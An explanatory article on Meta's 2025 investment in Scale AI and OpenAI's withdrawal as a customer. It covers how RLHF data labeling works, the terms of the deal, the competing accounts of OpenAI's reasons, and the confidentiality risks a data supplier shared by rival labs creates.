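# OpenAI's withdrawal from Scale AI and Meta's 2025 investment

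## What did Scale AI do for OpenAI, and what did Meta buy?

Scale AI is a San Francisco company that supplies training data to AI developers. Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded it in 2016, and by 2025 its customers included OpenAI, Google and Meta, three of the frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable general AI models). In June 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired Wang, then Scale's chief executive, to lead Meta's AI work. Within days OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale, and news outlets reported that Google was leaving too.

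Scale built its business on data labeling, in which people write, rank, correct or tag examples that developers use to train or test a model. A company that recruits and manages these people is a data supplier. Scale was a shared supplier, meaning it served several competing developers at once, and until June 2025 none of them owned a large part of it.

### From a labeler's choice to a trained model

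Scale first worked with OpenAI by labeling data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model trained only on internet text is good at continuing text, but not necessarily at doing what a user asks. RLHF narrows this gap by turning people's judgments of the model's answers into a reward that the model is trained to increase. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to train models to summarize Reddit posts.

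A 20-year-old man writes that he is nervous about his first ever date tomorrow, when he and the girl will cycle to the beach, and he asks for tips. A labeler reads his post and two summaries of it. Summary A says he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and what to do. Summary B says he is going on his first ever date, cycling to the beach, and is a bit nervous and excited and wants tips. Both are accurate, but OpenAI's standard was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who will never read it. Summary B keeps the fact that this is his first date, which is why he is asking. The labeler might therefore choose B over A, and the lab pays for that choice.

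OpenAI then used tens of thousands of such choices to train a second network, the reward model. It takes a post and a summary and returns a single number, r, as a score. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ(r(B) − r(A))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so σ(r(B) − r(A)) can estimate the probability that a labeler prefers B. In a made-up example, if the untrained network scores A higher by 0.3, the estimate is about 0.43 and the loss is 0.85. If training then puts B ahead by 2, the estimate rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13.

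The last step doesn't involve the labeler. The language model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce summaries that score higher. A penalty for straying too far from the original model keeps the output close to the kind of text for which the reward model's scores are meaningful. The method worked well enough to explain why labs kept paying for it. People preferred the summaries of a small model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries.

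### OpenAI and Scale, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI was already using Scale's labelers in its first RLHF work on language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) names Scale as the source of its labels and names no other. OpenAI's software sent Scale a text and four candidate continuations or summaries, and Scale sent back the number of the one its labeler liked best. To explain the task, the researchers gave Scale written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. They used about 5,000 of the labelers' judgments to train a model to match a tone, such as cheerful or vividly descriptive, and 60,000 to train one to summarize.

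The results were mixed, partly because of the labels. On four-way choices, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with Scale's labelers 38% of the time on the cheerfulness task and 46% on Reddit summaries. Their summarization models learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source in 71% of cases for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. One explanation Ziegler and colleagues offer is that labelers in a hurry rewarded copying because checking for copied text is a fast way to check for accuracy, and the quality checks failed to catch this. They credit Scale with significant work on those checks, which had to run while the model was still training, and thank Scale's staff by name. The episode illustrates why a lab cares who its labelers are, since the model learns from their shortcuts.

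OpenAI responded by managing labelers more closely and finding more of them elsewhere. For its 2020 Reddit project, it recruited through Scale, Lionbridge (another labeling service) and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Stiennon and colleagues trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and raised agreement between labelers and researchers to 77%.

OpenAI used the same approach for InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale after a screening test that it designed and marked, but does not give the split between the two sources. Some labelers wrote model answers. Labelers also ranked between four and nine answers to a single prompt, which is an efficient way to collect comparisons because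 four ranked answers contain 6 pairs and nine contain 36. The team collected rankings for about 33,000 training prompts. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

OpenAI gave the labelers detailed instructions. They put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but for the final evaluations they were to favor answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, usually putting truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. They could make an exception for an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law. OpenAI's rule of thumb for hard cases was to choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. The labelers whom Scale and Upwork supplied could therefore read how OpenAI wanted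 its models to behave and see samples of how they behaved so far.

Scale was OpenAI's only named source of labels in 2019, one of three in 2020 and one of two for InstructGPT. At least in its published projects, OpenAI had never relied on Scale alone for human feedback for long.

In August 2023, Scale was also selling services around OpenAI's product to other companies. OpenAI had just opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a finished model a little further on its own data, and it announced Scale as "a preferred partner" to help companies do this. Scale AI's *OpenAI Names Scale as Preferred Partner to Fine-Tune GPT-3.5* (2023) omits the "a" in its headline. Scale had early access to the fine-tuning tools and used them for Brex, a financial company that wanted software to write memos for employees' expenses. The model fine-tuned on Brex data that Scale had labeled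 beat the standard GPT-3.5 Turbo 66% of the time. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, praised Scale's experience with business customers. The partnership shows that the two companies were on good terms in 2023, but not how much training data OpenAI was buying for itself.

### The price

Meta's plans first became public on June 8, 2025, when Carnevali, Ghaffary and colleagues (2025) reported the negotiations for Bloomberg in *Meta in talks for Scale AI investment that could top $10 billion*. Meta and Scale announced the deal late on Thursday, June 12. A Meta spokesperson was already calling it final, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Meta's later securities filing gives the completion date only as June 2025.

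Scale put the price at $14.3 billion and its resulting value at more than $29 billion, Fortune (2025) reported the next morning. At $14.3 billion for 49%, the whole company was worth 14.3 ÷ 0.49, or about $29.2 billion. That was roughly double the $14 billion at which investors had valued Scale in a May 2024 funding round that Meta had joined.

Other figures are still in circulation. Press reports two days before the announcement gave $14.8 billion, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported "around $15 billion". The differences most likely come from rounding and from early figures supplied by people close to the talks. In September, Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) rounded the same deal down to $14 billion. An investment of $14.8 billion would value the company at $30.2 billion, which fits Scale's announcement less well.

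In its quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Meta (2025) recorded $13.79 billion "out of the total consideration" as an equity investment in Scale. That is about half a billion dollars less than the announced price, and Meta does not identify in its note on the investment where it recorded the rest. The difference may be pay for the people who moved, but that is a guess. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Susan Li, the finance chief, mentioned $15.1 billion of investments in private companies during the quarter. Most of that was for Scale, but it also includes other deals.

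Most of the money apparently went to Scale's shareholders rather than to the company. *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal*, from Newcomer, a newsletter on startups and their investors, describes the payment as structured like a dividend, with existing shareholders receiving cash and keeping their shares. Scale confirmed that employees and investors would share in the proceeds. In an ordinary funding round, the company gets the cash to spend on growth, so "Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale" is slightly misleading.

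### What Meta could and could not control

Formally, Meta bought very little control. Its 49% stake carries no votes, and Scale remained an independent company. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer and a former Uber Eats executive, became interim chief executive, and only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees followed Wang. Meta told the Commission that it did not have "significant influence" over Scale's operations. In American accounting rules, an investor is presumed to have such influence once it holds 20% of a company's voting stock, so the presumption does not apply to Meta's stake. The classification is Meta's own, and it does not show how much contact there is between people at the two companies.

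The newsletter Newcomer, citing a person familiar with the terms, reported that Meta would transfer the voting rights on its shares to Wang, who had not previously controlled Scale's votes. If this is true, "non-voting" would be accurate for Meta as a company, but one of its most senior executives would hold the votes. The claim is best treated as unconfirmed because it comes from one unnamed person speaking about a deal still in progress, and Meta did not mention such a transfer in its note on the investment.

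Wang's place on Scale's board is much better established. In June 2025, both companies planned for him to stay on as a director after he left for Meta. In a December 2026 Fortune article, *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel*, Estrada (2026) calls him Scale's chair as well as Meta's chief AI officer. By then Scale had a permanent chief executive, Francis deSouza, and Meta was still a customer. A director helps oversee a company's management and ordinarily sees more of its business than an outside shareholder does. So Meta's most direct connection to Scale was through Wang himself, whatever rights its shares gave it.

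Droege spent much of his first weeks on this point. He said in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) that Meta had been a customer since 2019 and would get no "preferential access" to anything. Other labs' contracts were at stake, so he had every reason to say so. The companies had also announced that they would substantially expand their commercial relationship, and Meta's spokesperson said they would deepen their joint work on data for AI models. Scale was therefore going to depend more on the customer that owned half of it, though this doesn't contradict what Droege said.

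### An investment or a hire?

Scale's investors argued about what kind of deal this was. According to Newcomer, they had two Microsoft precedents in mind. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and left it to grow as a separate company. It had also hired Inflection AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and a number of his colleagues, made sure the startup's investors got their money back, and left a much smaller business behind. Google had done something similar with the chatbot company Character.AI.

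Scale pitched the deal to its backers as an investment in a company that would keep growing. Shareholders kept a stake in that growth, and Meta argued that its own sales force could more than replace any revenue lost from rival labs by selling Scale's services to other businesses. At least one later-stage investor disagreed, telling a newsletter that "there's not a future of Scale as Scale" and calling the deal essentially an exit. Wang's farewell memo to staff gives this view some support. OODA Loop's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang confirms departure for Meta* quotes him as writing that opportunities of this size "often come at a cost", which in this case was his departure.

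*A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) retells the account that Wang and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, themselves gave in October 2026 on a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. Meta had released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 to a lukewarm reception, and Zuckerberg was looking for advice. Wang received a message asking whether he had time for a call, and the two talked for about 44 minutes. Two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Its first principle was "talent density", the idea that a small team of very good people beats a large one, and its second was a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg was ready to rebuild the team and needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs. Zuckerberg said he had thought for years that Wang was the sharpest entrepreneur of his generation.

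This account is about finding a person, and it comes from two men with an interest in making the hire look shrewd. They gave it sixteen months later, in the week Meta released a model it was proud of. But what Zuckerberg said at the time is consistent with it. In his prepared remarks to investors in July 2025, he introduced Wang as the leader of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs and never mentioned Scale. Li brought up the stake, in a sentence about where the quarter's cash had gone.

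On balance, the deal was more about hiring Wang than about investing in Scale. Meta had been buying data from Scale for six years and could have bought more without owning any of the company, but a supply contract would not have brought it Wang. The investment was still more than a way to hire him, since Meta kept both the shares and the supplier, and Scale was still in business at the end of 2026. The distinction hardly mattered to Scale's other customers, because either way a director of their data supplier now ran a competitor's AI lab. Newcomer was already writing that Scale would surely lose business from Google and OpenAI.

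## Why did OpenAI stop using Scale?

OpenAI denied that it left Scale because of Meta's investment. It said it had outgrown Scale and had started winding down the work months before the deal. The obvious alternative is that OpenAI left because a competitor had just bought nearly half of its supplier. The day after the announcement, Axios wrote that other big AI companies might be wary of sharing data with a company so close to Meta. Both explanations could be partly right, and the order of events helps to distinguish them.

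### June 8 to June 18, 2025

OpenAI was still a Scale customer when Bloomberg revealed Meta's talks with the company on June 8. Fortune (2025), which republished the story, named OpenAI and Microsoft among Scale's customers.

Four days later, on the day Meta and Scale announced the deal, Forbes reported that OpenAI had been winding down its work with Scale for months. Reuters gave a similar account on June 13, in a story that the Sri Lankan news site Ada Derana reprinted as *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). Unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI had decided to pull back "several months ago" and that it spent far less with Scale than Google did. OpenAI declined to comment.

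Reuters published a second story that same Friday that seemed to contradict the first. *OpenAI to continue working with Scale AI after Meta deal* (Mukherjee, 2025) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told an audience at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, that OpenAI would keep using Scale. Friar argued that acquisitions were bound to happen and that companies would slow innovation if they reacted by trying to "ice each other out". Friar also said that OpenAI bought data from "many vendors" and that smarter models called for "real expertise".

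Nobody at OpenAI publicly reconciled the two stories over the weekend. On Monday, June 16, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported Friar's plan to keep working with Scale and noted that OpenAI had reportedly pulled back "some of its business" months earlier. By then, OpenAI's spokespeople were steering journalists toward the second story. They declined to comment when TIME asked about Scale but pointed to the Forbes article, according to *How Meta's $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025).

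On June 18, five days after Friar's remarks were in the news, a spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Is Phasing Out Its Work With Scale AI After Meta Deal*, 2025).

### OpenAI's reasons

*OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) gives the fullest version of OpenAI's account. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Scale supplied a small fraction of OpenAI's data and that OpenAI was already reducing its reliance on Scale when Meta took its stake. According to the spokesperson, OpenAI had concluded over the previous six to twelve months that it needed more data expertise than Scale could provide. It had been looking for suppliers of more specialized data to train more advanced models.

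OpenAI would have begun to reach that conclusion between June and December 2024, counting back from June 2025. It released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, so the dates are at least plausible.

None of this shows that the Meta deal made no difference. A later event can still prompt a customer that is already pulling back to leave completely. Johnivan (2025) makes the stronger claim in the headline of *OpenAI Begins 'Phasing Out' Scale AI, but It's Not Because of Meta*, but the article presents it only as something the timeline implies. The firmest denial is second-hand and comes from TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*, which reports that OpenAI denied that its decision had to do with any risk of Meta accessing its trade secrets. OpenAI could still have had other Meta-related motives, such as not wanting to pay a company that a competitor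 half owns.

### Why newer models need expert data

Scale's labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts for OpenAI, a task that takes careful reading rather than specialist knowledge. Scale grew by organizing this kind of general labeling in bulk. Perrigo describes contractors, mostly in low-income countries such as India, Venezuela and the Philippines, who earned pennies per task for labeling images or answering simple questions.

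Reasoning models changed what the labs wanted to buy. These models write out a train of thought before they answer, and it can contain errors that only a specialist would notice. For example, a model might recommend a drip of ordinary saline for a patient with low blood sodium without first finding out why the sodium is low. In some patients, a hormone imbalance makes the body hold on to water while it passes salt, and saline can lower their sodium further. A kidney specialist would notice the missing step, but a general labeler would probably approve the answer because saline is salt water. A reward model trained on that approval would learn to score such answers highly.

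The specialist can also write out the right steps in the right order. Training data made by people with specialist skills is called expert data. According to Perrigo, the most lucrative kind now comes from people with PhDs who record exactly how they solve a problem, so that models can learn to imitate them. Jonathan Siddharth, chief executive of Scale's competitor Turing, told TIME that in some areas a single expert is no longer enough and a lab needs a team.

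OpenAI was also building agents, which carry out tasks with limited input from the user. Small errors matter more for agents because each action builds on the last. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will do so 82% of the time. Improving accuracy from 95% to 99% takes training data from people who can catch the rarer mistakes, and in professional work those people are usually members of the profession.

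A single expert annotation could cost as much as $100 in 2025, according to the Reuters story in Ada Derana. At that price, one annotation for each of the roughly 33,000 prompts that OpenAI used to collect rankings for InstructGPT would cost about $3.3 million.

So OpenAI's needs had changed, but Scale also sold expert data, which weakens OpenAI's explanation. According to the same Reuters story, Scale earned most of its revenue by charging AI developers for access to trainers with specialist knowledge, from historians to scientists, some with doctorates. Metz also notes that Scale had been recruiting better-paid contractors with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees.

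Since Scale did have experts, "more expertise than Scale could provide" may mean that it had too few in the fields OpenAI cared about, or that newer companies were better at finding them. One unnamed source told Bloomberg that OpenAI was relying more on such companies, including Mercor, a former tech-recruiting business. But OpenAI gave no example of a job that Scale had done badly or turned down, and Scale declined to comment on OpenAI's decision. In a public letter that week, Droege said the deal was "not a pivot or a winding down", which addressed whether Scale would stay in business, not whether it had enough expertise.

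### How well OpenAI's account holds up

The claim that Scale was a small supplier to OpenAI is easy to believe. Garrett Lord, chief executive of Handshake, another Scale competitor, told TIME that each leading AI company was spending around $1 billion a year on human data. Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to pay it about $200 million in 2025, and OpenAI spent far less on Scale than Google did. Even $100 million would have been a tenth of a $1 billion budget. This is a rough check, because Lord sells to these labs and gains from making the market sound big, but "small fraction" would be false only if Scale had been much more important to OpenAI than anyone reported.

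The significance of the small fraction is less clear. If OpenAI had been cutting back for months, the fraction would be small whatever the reason for the cuts. Perrigo still calls OpenAI one of Scale's "major clients", which is hard to reconcile with how little OpenAI seems to have paid. Scale's 2024 revenue was $870 million, close to Lord's estimate of a lab's yearly data budget, so a sum that was minor for OpenAI would have been fairly minor for Scale too. That description may reflect earlier years, or Scale may have valued OpenAI's name more than its payments.

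The claim that OpenAI was already cutting back has better support. Forbes and Reuters both reported it before the spokesperson confirmed anything, so OpenAI did not invent the story on June 18 to explain an awkward decision. But both reports appeared after June 8, when the industry knew about Meta's talks, and both concern events months earlier. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted the company to look unbothered by Meta already had a reason to stress how early the cuts began. A contract that lapsed in early 2025 would be much stronger evidence, but OpenAI never published one.

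Some coverage also confused the order of events. Perrigo writes that OpenAI reportedly began winding down its work "in the wake of the deal", but OpenAI had pointed TIME to a Forbes article that put the start months before the deal. The Forbes and Reuters version is more credible on this point because it agrees with what OpenAI later said officially and nothing published that month directly contradicts it.

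Friar's remarks are the main evidence against OpenAI's account. Friar told a conference that OpenAI would keep using Scale, and a finance chief would normally know if the company was about to drop a well-known supplier. Friar is also the only OpenAI employee these reports quote by name on the subject. The spokesperson in Bloomberg's story spoke for the company but is not named, and everything else about OpenAI's decision comes from unnamed sources.

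But it fits better than the headlines suggest. The promise to keep working with Scale is Reuters' paraphrase. In the words Mukherjee and Nolan quote directly, Friar argues generally against shunning companies because of who buys them, and doesn't say how much OpenAI would buy from Scale or for how long. Friar's comments about having many suppliers and needing real expertise are close to what the spokesperson said five days later. A customer phasing out a supplier also keeps working with it for a while. Friar may simply have been giving a polite answer about a supplier that no longer mattered much.

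Friar was in effect saying that an acquisition was no reason to leave. Taken at face value, this supports OpenAI's claim that Meta's stake didn't drive the decision, but it undercuts the claim that OpenAI was already leaving. If Friar meant it, either OpenAI changed its mind about acquisitions within five days, or it was leaving for other reasons and Friar chose not to say so.

OpenAI confirmed the break six days after Meta and Scale announced their deal, but the date of the confirmation is weak evidence of when OpenAI made the decision. The deal prompted journalists to ask. In March 2025, few people outside the industry would have cared that OpenAI was buying less from one of its data suppliers.

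Scale's competitors had stronger evidence that the deal itself led customers to leave. Lord said demand for Handshake's services had "tripled overnight", a jump that would not result from plans labs had been carrying out gradually for months. However, Lord did not name the customers, and a Scale spokesperson complained to TIME that smaller competitors were spreading false claims for their own gain. Lord's figure makes it likely that some labs reacted to Meta's investment, but it does not show that OpenAI was one of them.

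### Cutting back and stopping

The accounts conflict much less if OpenAI made two decisions, first to reduce its work with Scale and later to end it. The sources who spoke to Reuters before the confirmation said that OpenAI had decided to "pull back", and Nolan applied this to only some of its business. The spokesperson similarly said that before the deal OpenAI was winding down its *reliance* on Scale, which a company can do while keeping a small contract for years. On June 18, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing the work out altogether.

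OpenAI may have cut back its work with Scale for one reason and ended it for another. A shortage of suitable experts explains why OpenAI would move its hardest projects elsewhere, but it explains less well why OpenAI would drop Scale entirely, since a lab with many suppliers can keep one for the jobs it does well. Meta's stake would explain why OpenAI left altogether. Leaving would also have been easy by June 2025, because OpenAI had already moved most of its work.

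Google, another of Scale's big customers, is a useful comparison. Reuters' sources said that it had been spreading its data work among more suppliers for over a year, but that Meta's deal led it to seek a way out of all its key contracts with Scale. If this is right, Google had different reasons for using more suppliers and for trying to leave Scale.

OpenAI's statements may describe one decision rather than two. Spokespeople and anonymous sources don't choose verbs as carefully as lawyers do, so "pull back", "wind down" and "phase out" could all refer to a single plan to end the work entirely. OpenAI also had less to fear from Meta as its work with Scale shrank, so it might have ended the remaining work without outside pressure. And the two-decision story is attractive partly because it fits everyone's account, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of it.

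OpenAI probably cut back its work with Scale because it wanted experts whom it thought others could supply better. Meta's stake probably then led OpenAI to stop using Scale entirely, or at least to stop sooner. Several reports and an official statement support the first claim. The second is an inference from Friar's remarks, Google's behavior, and how little sense it would make for OpenAI to ignore who owned its supplier.

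Contract dates could settle why OpenAI stopped using Scale, but neither company published them. The companies also did not disclose what OpenAI paid Scale, which projects the phase-out affected or when the work was due to end. If OpenAI had given notice on its remaining contracts before June 8, Meta's stake could not have caused the exit. If it gave notice between June 13 and June 18, the expertise explanation would seem incomplete. It is not certain that the work ended, since *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still lists OpenAI among the labs that Scale's frontier data team serves.

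## What could a shared supplier reveal to a rival?

OpenAI denied that Meta's stake had influenced its decision, but five sources told Reuters that the stake worried Meta's competitors. According to the story reprinted by Ada Derana, these companies feared that working with Scale could expose their research priorities and plans to Meta, because they often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products. Garrett Lord of Handshake told TIME that no carmaker wants competitors in its factory watching how it runs.

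Such secrets can be valuable even if they don't last. Industry insiders told TIME that labs tend to converge on the same training strategies over time, so secrecy gives a lab a longer lead, which a leak would shorten.

### What a lab hands over

Task instructions are probably the easiest material for a rival to learn from, because the lab has already put its thinking into plain words. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale kept client documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. According to the summary in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025), at least seven of them were confidential Google manuals. These described specific problems with Bard, Google's chatbot, such as difficulty with complex questions, and included instructions for Scale's workers on how to address them. A competitor who read the manuals would have learned Bard's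 weaknesses and how Google was trying to fix them.

A rubric, a written list of criteria for grading answers, is more directly useful. For the patient with low blood sodium, a doctor might write a rubric that gives three points for asking why the sodium is low and two for warning against raising it too quickly, and takes off five for recommending saline straight away. The lab can then use one language model to grade another's answers against the rubric thousands of times without the doctor. A competitor with the question and the rubric could use them to train its own model in the same way.

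A single prompt reveals little, but a large collection shows which situations a lab wants its model to handle. The exposed documents included 700 prompts for Project Xylophone, which Elon Musk's company xAI was using to improve its chatbot's conversation on a wide range of topics.

Answers from an unreleased model show how good the lab's next product is. Giving the model a code name would not help much, since anyone who grades its answers for months can see whether they are improving. A competitor with enough of these answers could also train its own model to imitate them.

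A rival that sees a lab's test set can tell what the lab is trying to improve, and the test loses its value once it leaks. A model trained on the questions will score well whether or not it has the skill, so the lab that paid for the test may lose more than the rival gains.

A supplier can also learn how capable a model is from the tasks that the lab accepts. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts, so it learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build these tasks. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model passes at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A supplier that builds tasks to this specification has to find out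 roughly where the model starts to fail.

A supplier could also reveal a lab's orders. To do their jobs, its managers need to know how much each lab is buying and in which fields. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) infer the labs' strategies from their purchases. They report that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites, often at about $20,000 each, to develop and train ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online. A supplier that received a large part of that order could have guessed what OpenAI was building.

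### A sudden order for tax experts

Suppose a lab usually buys 100 tax-accounting tasks a quarter from one supplier and then orders 3,000. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, so at $1,000 each the order would cost $3 million.

A competitor hears about the order. It had estimated a 10% chance that the lab would release a tax product within a year, and it thinks an order like this is six times as likely if the lab is planning one as it is otherwise. The competitor's odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, which is a probability of 40%. (These figures are invented.)

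The competitor would learn more from the order's details. If the lab wants the tasks set inside a copy of a tax-filing program, it is probably training an agent to fill in returns. If the competitor considers that detail four times as likely when a product is on the way as when one isn't, and independent of the order's size, the odds of a product become 24:9, or a probability of about 73%. The delivery dates are also useful, because the lab can't finish training on the tasks before they arrive.

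The lab could pay the supplier not to sell the same tasks to anyone else. Two founders of startups in this market independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much, which would bring the bill to between $12 million and $15 million. Some of that premium compensates the supplier for lost sales. But exclusivity only stops competitors from buying the tasks. People at the supplier still know that the lab ordered them and that it cared enough to pay extra.

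The competitor could respond by ordering similar tasks elsewhere or by launching its own tax product earlier. It could also misread the orders, because the lab may be fixing a weakness that users complained about or running an experiment that will come to nothing. Labs also split their orders among suppliers. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen companies that build training environments, and each sees only its own part.

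A lab can also keep some of the content from its suppliers. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has a private platform, Feather, for processing contractors' data. But a supplier that recruits the contractors still knows how many tax accountants OpenAI asked for.

### Google, Microsoft and xAI

Google is the clearest case of a customer reacting to this risk. Five sources told Reuters that Google planned to cut ties with Scale after the news of Meta's stake. That same week, Google talked to several of Scale's competitors about moving much of the work, and two sources said the structure of data-labeling contracts would let it move quickly. Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, roughly 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025. Kourabi and Patel put Scale's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, which would make Google's share at most 11%,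 but it would still be a very large customer to lose.

Google did not publicly confirm any of this at the time. It declined to comment to Reuters and to CNBC, whose story appears on Newsio as *Scale AI not 'winding down' following Meta deal*. But when TIME asked, Google's spokespeople pointed to reports that it was winding down its work with Scale, which suggests the reports were right. Nguyen (2025), in *How Meta's $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up*, writes that Google itself said it would leave, but Reuters got the news from unnamed sources.

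Nguyen also relays Business Insider's interviews with Scale's contractors. One who had worked on Google tasks said that work "may have dried up almost completely". Three others said their Xylophone projects for xAI had been on hold since the Meta deal. These accounts show that work stopped, though the customers may not have left for good.

The evidence on Microsoft and xAI is thinner. Reuters reported that Microsoft was backing away and, from a single source, that xAI was looking to exit. Microsoft declined to comment and xAI didn't respond. Of the four reported departures, only OpenAI's was confirmed. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote that multiple labs had mostly stopped using Scale to keep Meta away from the data they wanted most, but did not name the labs.

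### The suppliers that called themselves neutral

Scale's competitors tried to win its customers. Jonathan Siddharth of Turing told Reuters that neutrality was "no longer optional" and told TIME that Turing had added $50 million in potential contracts in two weeks. Appen advertised its "data neutrality", according to Briefly's *Scale AI's rivals say they're going hard to win its contractors*. The chief executive of Labelbox expected customers leaving Scale to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of the year. Both dollar figures describe potential or expected business, not actual sales.

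A supplier that no lab owns has less reason to favor one customer, but it still sees the work of several. In the post *Turing Is Switzerland*, Siddharth (2025) promised infrastructure that "works for every lab, never against one" and offered to share with labs "what we're seeing across the ecosystem". Siddharth probably meant general trends. But a company that works for all the frontier labs presumably learns about those trends partly from its customers, and with so few customers, it is hard to describe a trend without hinting at a particular lab's plans.

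Even a neutral supplier that leaks nothing may help a lab's competitors catch up through ordinary sales. Kourabi and Patel think that Surge, one of the largest suppliers to American labs, also sells to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to this kind of training environment played a huge part in improving those labs' models.

### What Scale promised

Scale gave its fullest reply on June 18, the day OpenAI confirmed it was leaving. In *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, a post on the company's blog, Lennon and Levinson (2025) wrote that Scale remained independent and would not give Meta access to its internal systems or to customers' confidential information. Meta would buy more from Scale, but under the same protections and restrictions as everyone else. They also wrote that Scale kept each customer's data separate and that outside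 firms regularly tested its security. Wang, who was keeping his board seat, would have no role in daily operations. He would have to protect confidential information and recuse himself where he had a conflict of interest. CNBC reported that day that Meta would have no voting power.

Scale's customers were worried about what Meta could find out, and Meta's lack of a vote limits only its say in what Scale does. Wang may hold the votes anyway, if Newcomer's single source was right.

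The promise not to share data is more relevant. If Scale kept it, nobody at Meta could simply look up one of Google's rubrics. Wang's recusal is harder to assess. Many of Scale's biggest customers competed with Meta, so Wang would have to sit out much of the board's discussions. Even a sales forecast that listed customers by name would show which labs were about to order more. Lennon and Levinson say the conflict rules cover "competitively sensitive information", which could include such a forecast, but they do not explain who decides what counts.

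These promises also don't cover what people remember. Albergotti (2025) points out in *Meta's $15 billion investment in Scale AI comes with a hidden perk* that Wang had run a company whose clients included almost all the top AI developers. Summer Yue, Scale's vice president of research, joined Meta's new lab in July 2025 to work on alignment and safety, according to TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025). Kourabi and Patel report that the people who moved from Scale mostly went into leadership, safety and evaluation.

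Lennon and Levinson mention the confidentiality duties of Scale's directors and employees but not those of former staff. Former staff were presumably still bound by agreements they had signed, and Nguyen, citing Forbes, reports that most of Scale's contracts required it to delete a customer's data when a project ended. But people would still remember what they had learned. For example, a former Scale manager might have seen a lab spend six months on a new kind of rubric and then drop it. If a colleague at Meta suggested the same idea, the manager could say it didn't sound promising, which would save Meta six months without anyone copying a file or naming a customer.

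Scale's own work for Meta raises a similar problem. Two sources told Albergotti that a big part of Meta's payment was an advance on future data work. (Meta later recorded nearly all of the price as an equity investment, so the advance may have been smaller than the sources suggested.) Keeping data separate would keep Google's rubrics out of Meta's projects, but a project manager who had learned to write good rubrics on Google's projects would also write better ones for Meta. This was true before the deal, but the deal gave Scale a much stronger reason to please Meta.

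### The open Google Docs

Within a week of Scale's blog post, Business Insider published its review of 85 Google Docs, totalling thousands of pages, from Scale's projects for Google, xAI and Meta. Anyone with the link could read the documents, including some marked "confidential", and could edit some of them. Contractors called the system "incredibly janky". Scale tried to disguise which client a project was for, but some files still carried Google's branding.

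Besides the Bard manuals and the Xylophone prompts, the documents described at least nine other xAI projects. Meta's files included labeled audio clips for training a chatbot to speak and standards for how expressive it should sound. Scale had also exposed information about thousands of its contractors, some of it in spreadsheets that listed private email addresses next to labels such as "low quality" and "cheating".

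A stranger could also have rewritten the instructions in the editable files and changed what a model learned, though Ticong does not mention anyone doing so. But the Bard manuals were probably more than a year old, since Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024, and a competitor would have learned little from them about Google's current models.

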